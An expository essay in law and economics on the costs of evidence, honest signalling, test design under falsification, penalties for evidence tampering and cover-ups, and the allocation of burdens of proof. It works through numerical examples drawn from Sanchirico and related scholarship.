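When the regulator asks for a higher level of care, enforcement costs change for two reasons. The firm presenting the evidence has been more careful, and the regulator may have to ask for different evidence. Sanchirico's Proposition 5 shows that the firm's greater care always lowers the average cost of presenting the same evidence. Otherwise, a firm could save money by taking less care and presenting that evidence anyway, and the regulator could not have induced the higher level of care. Asking for different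 evidence can raise or lower costs.

Both reduce costs in the earlier example with levels of care that cost $0, $4 and $10, where proof costs the firm $20 at the middle level and nothing at the highest. Of the $20 saving, $10 comes from having a more careful firm present the cheaper evidence, and $10 from switching to that evidence. Suppose the three levels of care leave harm of $15, $4 and $1:

| Level of care | Cost of care | Harm to others | Total without enforcement | Cost of evidence | Total with enforcement |
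|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | $0 | $15 | $15 | $0 | $15 |
| Middle | $4 | $4 | $8 | $20 | $28 |
| Highest | $10 | $1 | $11 | $0 | $11 |

If enforcement were free, the middle level of care would be best. Once the regulator counts the cost of evidence, it should demand the highest level, even though the last $6 spent on care prevents only $3 of harm.

Sanchirico uses this result to question the common complaint that lawsuits make people too careful. He cites a 1996 study by Kessler and McClellan, which found that the threat of being sued leads doctors to practise "defensive medicine". In his view, care counts as excessive in such studies if it exceeds the level that would be best if enforcement cost nothing, but it may be the right amount once the cost of enforcement is included.

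But Sanchirico's example depends on an unusual pattern of costs. Switching from the cheaper evidence to the more expensive kind costs the least careful firm an extra $5, the middle one $10 and the most careful one $15. One would normally expect additional proof to be easier for more careful firms, a pattern economists call single crossing. He acknowledges in a footnote that when single crossing holds, the switch never reduces enforcement costs.

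Suppose that each piece of evidence costs $4 after the lowest level of care, $2 after the middle and $1 after the highest. The regulator needs two pieces to induce the middle level, which cost the firm $4, and six to induce the highest, which cost it $6. Enforcing more care is now more expensive, because the need for more evidence outweighs the lower cost per piece. The proposition therefore gives a reason to doubt that stricter standards always cost more to enforce, but it doesn't show that they usually cost less. Applying it to doctors would require knowing how the cost of proving good treatment changes as treatment becomes more cautious.

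### Honest signals that cost almost nothing

Proof can be convincing without being costly for honest parties. In *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language*, Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom (2001) show that honest signals can cost nothing even when the sender's and receiver's interests conflict. This challenges the costly-signalling hypothesis in biology, which holds that animals' signals stay honest because they are costly to send. The paper constructs cost-free versions of two standard signalling models, by Grafen and Godfray. The authors advise measuring what a signal would cost an animal that departed from honest signalling, instead of what it costs honest animals.

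In Sanchirico's terms, the cost of evidence after compliance could be zero. If false evidence cost $100,000 or more, a fine of $100,000 would still make the firm comply. Nobody would spend anything on proof, because only a cheating firm would bear the expense and no firm would cheat.

Other biologists and anthropologists draw a similar distinction. Bergstrom and Lachmann, in *Signalling Among Relatives. III. Talk is cheap*, model one relative asking another for help and find that honest signals without cost are possible and better for everyone than costly ones. They had in mind evidence that nestling birds use little energy when they beg. Relatives share some interests, so this result applies less directly to a firm and its regulator than the 2001 paper does. Cronk, in *The application of animal signaling theory to human phenomena*, adds that some of the costs senders bear do nothing to keep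 them honest.

This gives regulators a reason to look for evidence that good conduct produces anyway, such as a factory's electricity bills and invoices for filter parts. Asking for those records can make lying more expensive at little cost to honest firms, whereas asking for another expert report raises costs for every firm.

### When everyone inflates the claim

In the examples so far, evidence is either true or false. People can also exaggerate, and a small exaggeration usually costs less than a large one. Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (2009) models this with a sender who wants a listener to believe something better than the truth. Kartik finds that nearly every sender exaggerates. However high the cost of lying, some senders at the top of the scale make identical claims.

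Suppose firms report their safety on a scale, and each point the regulator credits them with is worth $100 to them. Exaggerating by *b* points costs $25*b*². Beyond two points, exaggerating further costs more than it gains, so firms exaggerate by about two points, or less near the bottom of the scale. A regulator who understands this subtracts the exaggeration to find the true score. But if a firm with a true score of six reported six, the regulator would take it for a four. Honest firms therefore have to exaggerate too, and each spends about $100 to be believed.

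If each point were worth $200, firms would exaggerate by about four points and spend about $400 doing so. If the scale ends at ten, the best firms all claim ten, so the regulator can't correct for their exaggeration or tell them apart. Kartik's model has no official who sets the scale or decides in advance how to respond, so it leaves open how a regulator should design its demands when it expects exaggeration.

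### Setting the pass mark above the true standard

Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022), in *Test Design under Falsification*, work out the best test for an official who must approve or reject an applicant. The official wants to approve only applicants whose true quality meets a certain standard, while the applicant wants approval whatever its quality. Before the test, the applicant can secretly falsify what goes into it, at a cost that rises with the size of the falsification. The official commits to the test in advance.

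One solution is to set the pass mark above the true standard and let applicants who meet the standard falsify their results to reach it. Suppose the true standard is 50, approval is worth $100,000, and each point of falsification costs $100,000. With a pass mark of 50, applicants with true scores from 49 up would pass, because raising a 49 to a 50 costs no more than approval is worth. With a pass mark of 51, an applicant at 49.5 would have to spend $150,000, so it gives up, while one at 50.5 spends $50,000 and passes. The official approves exactly the applicants who meet the true standard, although some of their results are false.

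Perez-Richet and Skreta call this "productive falsification" and show that the best test has to involve it. Without it, the official would have to either give qualified applicants a lower chance of approval or tempt unqualified ones to cheat.

A higher pass mark has limits if no applicant could plausibly score above a certain level. Suppose true scores are spread evenly between 40 and 52, so that a pass mark above 52 makes no sense. The best test then depends on how expensive falsification is:

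| Cost of faking one point | Pass mark | Chance of approval for an applicant who meets the standard | Chance of approval for an applicant at 49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 51 | 100% | 0% |
| $25,000 | 52 | 100% | 25% |
| $10,000 | 52 | 40% | 10% |

If faking costs $25,000 a point, an applicant at 49 could reach 52 for $75,000 and end up $25,000 better off. To remove that incentive, the official approves a quarter of the applicants who honestly score 49, which gives each of them a chance worth the same $25,000. At $10,000 a point, faking is so cheap that guaranteeing approval at 52 would attract many applicants far below the standard, so the official has to turn away some good applicants to make cheating less attractive. If faking is free, the official learns nothing from the test.

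When faking gets more expensive, applicants on average gain if its cost is in the low or high range and lose if it is in the middle range. The official always gains or is unaffected. Perez-Richet and Skreta judge a test by how well the official's decisions turn out, so they don't weigh accuracy against what honest applicants spend on falsifying. A regulator who counted that spending, as Sanchirico does, might prefer a lower pass mark and a few more mistakes. In Perez-Richet and Skreta's model, applicants' quality is fixed before the test, so the stricter pass mark sorts applicants without giving anyone a reason to improve.

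A stricter pass mark works only if faking a pass costs more for applicants further below it. Tightening the laboratory limit would have done little to separate Volkswagen's rigged cars from compliant ones, because faking a pass cost about the same however much a car polluted on the road. Perez-Richet and Skreta also consider tests that can detect how much an applicant has falsified. The official can then give less weight to results that were falsified more, which helps most when faking costs little.

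Some models assume that the official knows what faking costs, while *Score-based mechanisms* (2024) lets the cost also depend on each person's gaming ability. *Multi-dimensional Test Design* (2025) studies the form of the test, comparing a single test with a sequence of tests for applicants who can change how they appear. Either design can be better, depending on whether the applicant manipulates his results or invests in real improvement. Adding random elements to the tests has no value in that model.

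Cetemen and Dilmé (2026), in *Dynamic Test Design*, study testing over time, as when an employer keeps a new worker on probation. The employer can look for passes, which only hard work produces, or failures, which only slack work produces. A bad worker can imitate a good one by working hard, at a cost to himself. The evidence then no longer distinguishes the two, so the employer learns only if the tests leave a bad worker unwilling to imitate a good one.

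This limits how intensively the employer can test. Suppose imitating a good worker costs a bad worker $1,000 a day, and being hired would leave him $50,000 better off than staying on probation. If the employer looks only for passes, a good worker can have at most a 2 percent chance of passing each day, because with any higher chance the bad worker would gain by imitating him. When the job is worth more, the employer has to test less intensively and wait longer. Cetemen and Dilmé find that if imitation is cheap and probation is expensive, she should skip the tests and hire or fire at once.

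## Forging and destroying evidence, and how hard to punish it

When forgery is cheap, a regulator can demand proof that is harder to forge, but it can also punish forgers. Suppose new software has cut the cost of the false evidence in Sanchirico's main example from $140,000 to $100,000, and the fine for presenting no evidence is $150,000. Honest evidence still costs $20,000, so forging costs only $80,000 more. That is less than the $100,000 cost of complying, so no fine for presenting no evidence, however large, can make the firm comply. A penalty for forgery can, because it makes false evidence more expensive.

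Sanchirico (2004), in *Evidence Tampering*, asks how heavily courts and prosecutors should punish evidence tampering, which he defines as anything a party does to alter the evidence that events would naturally leave behind. A party can add to that evidence by forging a document or lying to an investigator, or reduce it by shredding files, taking care never to create them, or bribing a witness to stay away. He concedes that the line between tampering and legitimately preparing a case is thin, and may not exist in principle. He deals mainly with civil suits between private parties in American federal courts.

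The few scholars who had studied evidence tampering complained that it was widespread and that officials punished it too rarely and too lightly. They also complained that the rules covered only tampering close to a trial, so a company could escape them by destroying its files earlier. Sanchirico argues that both complaints assume a trial is a search for the truth about past events. He thinks the existing rules make more sense if the purpose of a trial is to influence conduct.

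### The data on how common tampering is

Judges and lawyers agreed almost unanimously that tampering was common, but Sanchirico found hardly any data to support them. The Harvard professor Charles Nesson never conducted the survey that several law review articles attributed to him, in which half of all litigators supposedly called the destruction of evidence a frequent or regular problem. He had taken the figure from a 1985 article by Deborah Rhode, who had taken it from an unpublished preliminary report of 1983 by Steven Pepe, miscited as "S. Pepke". Pepe had asked lawyers about "unfair or inadequate disclosures" before trial, and a lawyer could have said yes simply because she wanted to know more about her opponent's case.

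Wayne Brazil interviewed 180 litigators in the Chicago area in 1979, and 61 percent mentioned evasive answers, withheld information or non-compliance. He warned that they were not a representative sample. His category may include a lawyer who answers a badly worded question literally. When he asked directly about bad faith or a lack of candour, the lawyers said it had impeded the exchange of information before trial in 14 percent of their cases, on average.

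Scholars were still citing a 1954 study of paternity suits in which almost 90 percent of the parties, when confronted with a lie detector, admitted they had lied under oath. Its two authors were managers at a company that sold lie detector tests.

Prosecution figures are no better. In 1997 federal prosecutors filed 87 perjury cases out of 49,655, while California recorded 4,318 perjury arrests out of 326,768 felony arrests, about seven and a half times the federal share. But most of the California arrests came from one county that routinely added perjury charges to welfare fraud cases and then usually dropped them. Fewer than 500 of the arrests led to a perjury conviction. Even accurate figures would prove little, since few prosecutions could mean that officials ignore perjury or that hardly anyone commits it.

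Sanchirico provisionally accepts that tampering is "not uncommon" and that the legal system makes only a half-hearted effort to prevent it, because in two decades of writing on the subject he found no judge, lawyer or client who claimed the opposite, although such a claim would have been newsworthy. This is weak support, because a lawyer who has lost a case may easily suspect that the other side cheated. He then assumes both claims are true and asks whether they would show that something is wrong.

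### Penalties that stop tampering and penalties that tax it

In his example, a manufacturer first chooses a safe or an unsafe design for its product. When a lawsuit approaches, it decides whether to destroy documents such as test results. It destroys them if that would save it more in court than it costs, including the risk of punishment.

A marginal tamperer gains just enough from tampering to make it worthwhile, so a slightly higher penalty stops him. An infra-marginal tamperer gains enough to carry on despite the higher penalty, which therefore acts as a tax on him. Sanchirico shows that nearly all of the penalty's benefit for conduct before the hearing comes from its effect on infra-marginal tamperers.

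A firm that can forge evidence cheaply cares about the expected penalty for tampering, which is the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. If prosecutors catch one forger in ten and the penalty is $200,000, the expected penalty is $20,000.

| Expected tampering penalty | What a firm that did not comply would do | Its cost at the hearing | Saving from compliance | Does the firm comply? |
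|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | Forge the evidence | $100,000 | $80,000 | No |
| $20,000 | Forge the evidence | $120,000 | $100,000 | Just |
| $40,000 | Forge the evidence | $140,000 | $120,000 | Yes |
| $50,000 | Either | $150,000 | $130,000 | Yes |
| $80,000 | Pay the fine | $150,000 | $130,000 | Yes |

With an expected penalty of $20,000, a firm that had not complied would still forge the evidence, because forging would cost it $120,000, less than the $150,000 fine. But forging now costs as much as complying, so the firm complies. Until the expected penalty reaches $50,000, each extra dollar adds a dollar to the cost of misconduct.

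At a penalty of $50,000, the firm becomes a marginal tamperer. A slightly higher penalty would stop it from forging, but it would then pay the fine, which costs it the same $150,000. Raising the penalty above $50,000 therefore gives the firm no more reason to comply. A higher penalty would still help a board that wanted to know the truth, because a firm that pays the fine instead of forging reveals that it did not comply.

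Sanchirico describes the penalty for destroying evidence as a tax that unsafe manufacturers pay in secret. These manufacturers are more likely than safe ones to have something worth destroying, so a tax on destruction is indirectly a tax on unsafe design. The tax includes what the manufacturer spends on avoiding discovery and on defending itself if someone accuses it. It discourages unsafe design even if the court never learns that the product was unsafe.

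The tax works less well if honest parties sometimes pay it. Suppose the regulator wrongly punishes one compliant firm in fifty for forgery, at $200,000 each time. Proving compliance then costs an honest firm $24,000 on average instead of $20,000. With an expected penalty of $20,000 for forgers, compliance saves only $96,000, so the firm goes back to cheating. Sanchirico notes that heavier enforcement could increase these mistakes, or reduce them through more careful investigation.

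### Why a middling effort may be enough

In the example with one kind of firm, the benefit of raising the penalty is constant up to a point and then drops to zero. It shrinks more gradually if the stakes vary from case to case. Suppose an unsafe manufacturer could save $20,000, $40,000, $60,000 or $80,000 in court by shredding its test results, with each amount equally likely. It learns the amount when it is sued, and its only cost of shredding is the expected penalty. A safe manufacturer has nothing to shred.

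| Expected penalty | Cases in which an unsafe manufacturer shreds | What the penalty adds to the average cost of an unsafe design | Average amount by which the court undercharges |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 100% | $0 | $50,000 |
| $20,000 | 75% | $20,000 | $45,000 |
| $40,000 | 50% | $35,000 | $35,000 |
| $60,000 | 25% | $45,000 | $20,000 |
| $80,000 | 0% | $50,000 | $0 |

The first $20,000 of expected penalty for shredding evidence adds $20,000 to the cost of an unsafe design, because every unsafe manufacturer bears it. Raising the penalty from $60,000 to $80,000 adds only $5,000, because by then shredding is still worthwhile in only one case in four. Sanchirico calls the benefit of raising the penalty self-dampening.

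The benefit to truth-finding, by contrast, grows with each increase. The first $20,000 stops only the manufacturers who were misleading the court by $20,000, which cuts the average error by $5,000. The last increase stops those who were misleading it by $80,000, which cuts the average error by $20,000. He compares this to dragging a net further out to sea and catching bigger fish.

He therefore argues that stopping partway makes little sense if the goal is truth. If it was worth raising the expected penalty from zero to $40,000 to reduce the court's error by $15,000, raising it to $80,000 to reduce the error by another $35,000 must also be worthwhile, unless the second step costs far more. If the goal is good conduct, the first step yields a benefit of $35,000 and the second $15,000, so it may be right to stop after the first.

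Both patterns depend on the number of tamperers at each level. Suppose the four stakes, from lowest to highest, account for 60, 25, 10 and 5 percent of cases. The four increases in the penalty would then reduce the court's average error by $12,000, $10,000, $6,000 and $4,000. The benefit to truth would therefore shrink too, and moderate enforcement would suit either goal. Sanchirico accepts that the number of tamperers must fall eventually, but he finds it implausible that it falls quickly while enforcement is still weak and tampering widespread. But he has no data on this, and small lawsuits probably outnumber large ones by a wide margin. The benefit to conduct may also rise for a while before it falls. If a higher penalty cuts the chance of tampering from 5 to 3 percent after a safe design and from 20 to 19 percent after an unsafe one, the difference between them grows from 15 points to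 16. The difference cannot keep growing, because it is never larger than the chance after an unsafe design, which falls as the penalty rises.

His argument therefore shows only that the existing effort could be right. He openly presumes that the broad outline of the law makes sense until someone shows otherwise.

Sanchirico applies the same reasoning to how officials punish tampering. Catching one forger in ten and charging $200,000 gives a firm the same incentive to comply as catching one in two and charging $40,000. The second policy is better for finding the truth, since the court can correct the outcome each time it catches someone. American practice was closer to the first. Prosecutions were rare, but federal guidelines recommended ten to sixteen months in prison for a first offender, a penalty that would outweigh what most managers could gain by cutting corners on a product. Courts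 also seldom reopened a case won by tampering if a year or more had passed since the judgment. Sanchirico does not recommend taking this policy to the extreme, with a tiny chance of being caught and an enormous penalty, because parties spend more on fighting a case when more is at stake.

### Unpredictable proof and early destruction

Sanchirico found that the second complaint, that the rules ignore tampering long before a trial, was mostly right. Perjury requires an oath, and the strictest rules on disclosing documents apply only once a judge has issued an order. The broadest statute on obstruction of justice covers only proceedings that are already under way, and the Supreme Court read it narrowly in the case of Aguilar, a federal judge who lied to FBI agents while a grand jury was investigating him. Aguilar knew about the grand jury, but the Court held that lying to agents who might or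 might not testify before it did not violate the statute.

Companies could also adopt a document retention policy, under which they routinely destroyed old files, and judges rarely punished them if no particular lawsuit was expected. Congress widened the obstruction laws in 2002, after Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, shredded documents about the company. Sanchirico doubted that the new provisions covered such policies.

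One common defence of this pattern is that a company needs its records to run its business, so destroying them early harms the business. Late destruction would then be more tempting, and officials should concentrate on it. Sanchirico doubts that late destruction harms a company less overall. Copies multiply over time, and employees keep some of them. When the financier Ivan Boesky ordered the destruction of ledgers that recorded a secret agreement, his secretary had already made copies. Witnesses also remember recent shredding better.

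He argues instead that destroying evidence early brings a smaller benefit, because nobody can tell years in advance which pieces will matter. American courts admit almost anything relevant and let each side prove its case as it likes. To show the effect, he imagines an unsafe design that can leave up to twenty kinds of damaging evidence, and compares three rules for what the victim must present. In the comparison below, all the admissible evidence exists, each piece costs $10,000 to destroy, and losing the case costs the manufacturer $100,000.

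| What the victim must present | Pieces the manufacturer must destroy to be safe | Cost of destroying them |
|---|---|---|
| The single best piece | 1 | $10,000 |
| Any five of the best ten | 6 | $60,000 |
| Any ten of all twenty | 11 | $110,000 |

Under the last rule, losing the case costs the manufacturer less than destroying the evidence, and it has more reason to choose a safe design in the first place. Sanchirico compares the weaker kinds of evidence to decoys. A queen who fears assassins can send out several identical coaches, so that an attack on any one will probably miss her.

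The decoys also do harm, because weak evidence leads courts to hold more careful people liable. In another of his examples, half the population is careful, and courts wrongly decide a quarter of cases against careful defendants and a quarter of cases against careless ones. A broader rule of evidence then reduces the share of careless people who escape liability from 25 to 18 percent, but increases the share of careful people held liable from 25 to 30 percent. Carelessness now raises the chance of liability by 52 percentage points instead of 50, so two-thirds of the population is careful. Courts get 26 percent of cases wrong, because careful people, for whom errors are more common, make up a larger share of defendants. Someone who cares only about correct verdicts should prefer the old rule, even though it leaves more people careless.

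As a trial approaches, the uncertainty disappears and the decoys stop working. The manufacturer learns what the case is about from the victim's complaint. A court order to preserve a particular file reveals even more, since the other side would be unlikely to seek one for a worthless file. The manufacturer is then most tempted to destroy the file, and the penalties for doing so are heaviest. Sanchirico concludes that direct penalties deter destruction when unpredictability no longer does.

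This explanation is weaker for evidence that is obviously damaging from the start. A manufacturer whose own test shows that its product catches fire knows which document to shred before anyone sues. Judges partly cover such cases by asking whether the company had reason to expect a lawsuit, as an aircraft maker would after several similar crashes, but a company may shred the test before the first crash. Unpredictability also hurts honest firms that have to prove their good conduct, because they cannot tell which records to keep.

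### Covering up the cover-up

After Enron, American officials moved towards harsher punishment of tampering. In January 2003 the commission that writes the federal sentencing guidelines effectively doubled the recommended sentence for serious obstruction. *Detection Avoidance* (Sanchirico, 2006) gives a reason why such increases may achieve less than their supporters hoped.

A higher penalty discourages an offence, but it also gives those who still commit it more reason to hide it. Spending $10,000 to cut the chance of being caught by ten percentage points is worthwhile when the penalty is $200,000 but not when it is $80,000. The same is true when the offence is itself a cover-up. In the example with the cheap forgery, prosecutors catch one forger in ten and the penalty is $200,000. Suppose a forger can halve the chance of being caught by spending $8,000 to hide the forgery. The firm's expected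 loss from forging, including the $8,000, then falls from $20,000 to $18,000. Compliance now saves it only $98,000, so it stops complying. Raising the penalty to $250,000 restores compliance, but any firm that still forges evidence, perhaps because compliance is more expensive for it, now spends $8,000 on hiding the forgery.

*Evidence Tampering* treats this $8,000 as part of the tax that encourages good conduct. In *Detection Avoidance*, Sanchirico stresses that it is also waste, because the effort produces nothing of value. Both are true, and the waste matters most where many people break the rules regardless of the penalty.

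Officials could punish the second cover-up too, but that would encourage a third, in a regress like the one that affects perjury hearings. Punishing every cover-up equally doesn't solve the problem. A cover-up gives someone a better chance of escaping the penalty for whatever it hides, but he risks the penalty for the cover-up itself. For the risk to outweigh the gain, Sanchirico argues, the cover-up must carry a heavier penalty than the crime, the cover-up of the cover-up an even heavier one, and so on. No court could reliably tell these layers apart, and the federal guidelines suggested lower penalties for the later layers.

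He would therefore rely more on procedures that make efforts to deceive less productive without creating a new offence for people to hide. An investigator can use notes while questioning a witness who has none, which makes rehearsing a detailed false story less useful. Prosecutors can offer deals to employees who cooperate, which gives each employee a reason to keep a secret copy of a file the boss wants shredded.

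Making deception harder is not enough by itself, because a determined party may respond by trying harder. If a court starts to ask for two supporting witnesses instead of one, a driver with a lot at stake may hire a second liar. Questioning without notes gives her a reason to buy less coaching, because each extra hour is worth less. Sanchirico would keep penalties for tampering but recommends relying on them less than the state does for a crime such as theft. He also acknowledges that officials can abuse these techniques, as they can abuse penalties.

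### When punishing one kind of tampering backfires

Some ways of avoiding punishment cannot themselves be punished. A company can decide never to write down anything incriminating, and a defendant has the right to fight a criminal charge with all the lawyers he can afford. In *(Non)Regulable Avoidance and the Perils of Punishment*, Nussim and Tabbach examine what happens when the state punishes only the other kinds of avoidance. They find that this does not necessarily reduce either the total effort offenders put into avoidance or the underlying crime. It may be better to leave some punishable kinds unpunished, or even to subsidise them. They also question the heavier penalties for obstruction that followed Enron.

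A hypothetical factory shows how this can happen. Dumping one load of waste saves it $70,000, and dumping a second saves another $50,000. The fine is $100,000 per load, and inspectors are certain to find the waste if the factory keeps its logs. Shredding the logs costs $5,000 and reduces the chance of a fine to 60 percent. Never keeping logs reduces the chance to 40 percent but disrupts the business, which costs $38,000.

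| What the factory does | Profit if shredding is not punished | Profit with an expected penalty of $4,000 for shredding |
|---|---|---|
| Dumps one load and shreds the logs | $5,000 | $1,000 |
| Dumps two loads and shreds the logs | −$5,000 | −$9,000 |
| Dumps one load and keeps no logs | −$8,000 | −$8,000 |
| Dumps two loads and keeps no logs | $2,000 | $2,000 |

When the state punishes shredding, the factory stops keeping logs and dumps two loads instead of one. Its spending on avoidance rises from $5,000 to $38,000.

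The penalty has still made dumping less profitable, in line with the tax argument in *Evidence Tampering*. It has cut the most the factory can earn by dumping from $5,000 to $2,000, so a factory with slightly higher costs would have stopped dumping. The tax argument holds for the choice of whether to comply, because a penalty on one kind of tampering never makes misconduct more profitable overall. It can fail when offenders also choose how much harm to do, since the penalty may push them towards a kind of concealment with which further harm adds little to their costs.

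### Whether juries should punish tampering

For at least two centuries, when one party has tampered with evidence, English and American courts have let the other ask the jury to draw an adverse inference, which means treating the tampering as a reason to decide against the party who did it. In the usual example, the judge tells jurors they may assume that a missing document was unfavourable to the party who had it.

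Nance (2009), in *Evidentiary Foul Play*, argues that courts should drastically limit the use of adverse inferences, which are ambiguous and may prejudice the jury. His main objection is that they involve jurors, whose task is to decide the merits, in policing the parties' conduct before trial, which is the judge's job. Nance (2010), in *Adverse Inference About Adverse Inferences*, says the judge could instead treat a disputed point as settled against the offender (issue preclusion) or make a separate award of money.

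Sanchirico's *Evidence Tampering* gives different reasons to doubt the inference. Jurors are free to ignore it and may already suspect the worst without it. The judge also gives the instruction only if there is some sign of what the missing document contained, and that sign is often evidence that the jury can hear anyway.

The inference is also weak as a deterrent. In *Detection Avoidance* Sanchirico notes that it punishes a cover-up only by making the penalty for the original misconduct more likely. Suppose a company holds a document that would certainly cost it $150,000 in court. If it shreds the document, and a jury that hears about the shredding finds against it eight times in ten, it expects to lose $120,000, so it comes out ahead even if it is certain to be caught. Issue preclusion raises the loss to $150,000, the same as for handing the document over, so the company is still better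 off shredding if it has any chance of getting away with it. Only a separate award can make shredding the worse choice, and the award has to be large if detection is rare. If courts catch one such company in five, it must be at least $600,000 on top of the $150,000.

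## Which party should bear the burden of proof

In Sanchirico's main example, the firm has to prove that it complied, and it pays a fine if it presents nothing. The example seems to show that in any dispute about past conduct, the party whose conduct is at issue should bear the burden of proof. The firm knows what it did and keeps the records, and it has a reason to comply because false evidence costs more to produce than true evidence. A pedestrian hit by a car may not know what the driver was doing just before the accident, so by this reasoning a court should treat the driver as careless unless she proves that she took care.

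Sanchirico (2008), in *A Primary Activity Approach to Proof Burdens*, later reached the opposite conclusion for disputes in which both sides present evidence. He looks separately at the contest over each disputed fact. The incentive target is the party whose conduct the contest should influence. When the contest is about the driver's care, the driver is the target and the pedestrian is her adversary. He finds that the contest gives the target the strongest incentive when her adversary bears the burden of proof. He concedes that this is counterintuitive but points out that existing law typically assigns the burden this way.

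Lawyers use "burden of proof" for two duties. The burden of production is a duty to offer evidence on an issue, and the burden of persuasion is a duty to convince the court. *Burden of Persuasion in Argumentation* (2020) illustrates the difference with self-defence. In a criminal case, the defendant may have to produce evidence that she was defending herself, but the prosecution has to persuade the court that she wasn't.

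A court can decide who must present evidence independently of the standard of proof, meaning how sure the court must be. In *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation*, Hay and Spier (1997) imagine that both sides have a copy of a video that shows whether the defendant was careless, and that nobody disputes its authenticity. Both sides expect the court to rule for the plaintiff if neither plays the video. If the video isn't played, the court can infer that the defendant was careless, because otherwise he would have played it. This inference holds whether the court needs to be 1 percent sure or 99 percent sure.

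### How the adversary reacts

A companion paper, *Harnessing Adversarial Process*, examines how each side's spending on evidence responds to the other's. One side spends more when its opponent spends more and less when its opponent spends less, while the other side does the opposite. The rules of litigation determine which side does which. The paper argues that the incentive target should be the one who mimics her adversary, and that the adversary should spend less when she spends more.

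A simple contest shows why this could matter. It is an illustration and not Sanchirico's own model. A driver and an injured pedestrian dispute whether she was careful, and she must pay him $90,000 if she loses. She buys *x* units of evidence and he buys *y* units. Her chance of winning is:

*p* = *bx* / (*bx* + *y*)

The court gives a unit of her evidence *b* times the weight of a unit of his. If *b* is below 1, the court demands more evidence from her than from him, so she bears the burden, and if *b* is above 1, he bears it. His evidence costs $1 a unit, and hers costs *c*, which is $1 if she was careful and $2 if she was careless.

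Economists use formulas like this to model many kinds of contest. Skaperdas and Vaidya (2009), in *Persuasion as a Contest*, derive some of them from an audience that draws Bayesian inferences from each side's evidence. The audience's choice depends on the truth, its own biases and what each side spends, so *b* can represent a bias that the law deliberately gives the court.

Write *V* for the $90,000. The driver chooses *x* to maximise *Vp* − *cx*, and the pedestrian chooses *y* to maximise *V*(1 − *p*) − *y*. Each buys evidence until one more unit adds only as much to expected winnings as it costs:

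*Vby* / (*bx* + *y*)² = *c*  for the driver

*Vbx* / (*bx* + *y*)² = 1  for the pedestrian

Dividing the driver's equation by the pedestrian's gives *y* = *cx*, so the two sides spend the same amount of money. The driver's chance of winning is then *p* = *b*/(*b* + *c*). Each side spends *Vp*(1 − *p*), so contesting the case leaves the driver *Vp*² better off on average than conceding it.

| *b* | Careful driver's chance of winning | Careless driver's chance | What the careful driver keeps | What the careless driver keeps | Gain from care |
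|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 33% | 20% | $10,000 | $3,600 | $6,400 |
| 1 | 50% | 33% | $22,500 | $10,000 | $12,500 |
| 2 | 67% | 50% | $40,000 | $22,500 | $17,500 |
| 10 | 91% | 83% | $74,380 | $62,500 | $11,880 |

The gains from care are 0.071, 0.139, 0.194 and 0.132 of the stake. If care costs the driver $15,000, she takes care only in the third case, where the pedestrian bears a moderate burden. Putting the burden on the driver makes carelessness more expensive, but it also makes care more expensive, so care is no longer worthwhile.

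The pedestrian's reaction explains much of the difference. When *b* is 1/2, he spends $14,400 against a careless driver and $20,000 against a careful one, because the careful driver's evidence is cheaper and he responds to her presenting more of it. If he had spent only $14,400 against her, she would have kept about $17,000 instead of $10,000, so his response eliminates more than half of what she would have gained by taking care.

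When *b* is 2, he spends $22,500 against a careless driver and $20,000 against a careful one. Because he spends less against the careful driver, that driver keeps about $2,400 more. In this contest, the side more likely to win spends more when its opponent does, while the side more likely to lose spends less. Following the companion paper's advice therefore means making the target the likely winner.

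Tilting the contest further towards the driver eventually weakens her incentive to take care. When *b* is 10, even a careless driver wins five times in six, and the pedestrian has so little chance that neither side buys much evidence. The careful driver needs only about 7,400 units, so cheaper evidence saves her little. The gain from care peaks at roughly $18,200, when *b* is about 2.85 and the careful driver wins 74 percent of the time and the careless one 59 percent.

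The court can move the burden to the pedestrian without making trials more expensive. A careful driver and her opponent spend $40,000 between them whether *b* is 1/2 or 2, but the gain from care is almost three times as large when *b* is 2. If care cost only $10,000, the court could set *b* at 10. The driver would still take care, and the two sides would spend about $15,000 in total.

### What the court gives up by favouring the target

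*On the Optimal Burden of Proof* treats the strength of the burden as a policy tool, like the size of the penalty and the effort put into enforcement. It argues that all three must be set to balance deterrence against the risk of discouraging harmless or useful activity.

In the contest, favouring the driver reduces that risk. Suppose every driver will end up in such a dispute. A careful driver loses an average of $80,000 in evidence costs and payments to the pedestrian when *b* is 1/2, but $50,000 when *b* is 2. Someone who would gain $60,000 from driving, after paying for care, will therefore drive when *b* is 2 but not when it is 1/2.

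But the second rule also reduces what a careless driver loses. Suppose taking care would cost a driver $20,000, more than she could gain from it under either rule. If she drives, she will be careless and lose $86,400 on average when *b* is 1/2 and $67,500 when *b* is 2. If driving is worth $75,000 to her, only the first rule keeps her off the road. Sanchirico's finding concerns how strongly a contest encourages care. It doesn't cover how a court should deal with people who will be careless under any rule and whose best response would be to stay at home.

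### When the adversary does not know what happened

The illustration assumes that the pedestrian knows whether the driver was careful, because he chooses his spending in response to the cost of her evidence. Many accident victims have no such knowledge. Suppose instead that he expects drivers to be careful and spends the same against all of them. A careless driver then faces an opponent who fights no harder and no less hard than he would against a careful one:

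| *b* | Gain from care if the pedestrian knows | Gain from care if he does not know |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | $6,400 | $9,706 |
| 1 | $12,500 | $14,779 |
| 2 | $17,500 | $14,853 |
| 10 | $11,880 | $6,034 |

The best value of *b* is now about 1.41, with a gain of about $15,400. The court should still favour the driver, but much less than before. Treating the two sides equally (*b* = 1) would reduce the gain by only about $700.

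Sorokin and Matros (2026), in *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests*, identify another limit of this kind of formula. In standard contests of this type, more effort by the leading side makes the trailing side's effort less effective by assumption. In real disputes the reverse can happen. A driver who calls a fifth expert may give the pedestrian's lawyer more contradictions to expose. Sorokin and Matros study contests in which the leader's effort can either raise or lower the trailing side's effectiveness. If it raises the pedestrian's effectiveness, he may fight harder when the driver presents more evidence, even though he is likely to lose, and favouring her may no longer make him retreat. The illustration therefore shows how Sanchirico's result can arise, but not how often it will.

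### Why the single-party model gives a different answer

In Sanchirico's main example, nobody opposes the firm. If the review board did not require the firm to prove anything, the firm would win by staying silent, whether or not it had complied, so compliance would save it nothing at the hearing. The board has to put the burden on the firm because the firm is the board's only source of evidence.

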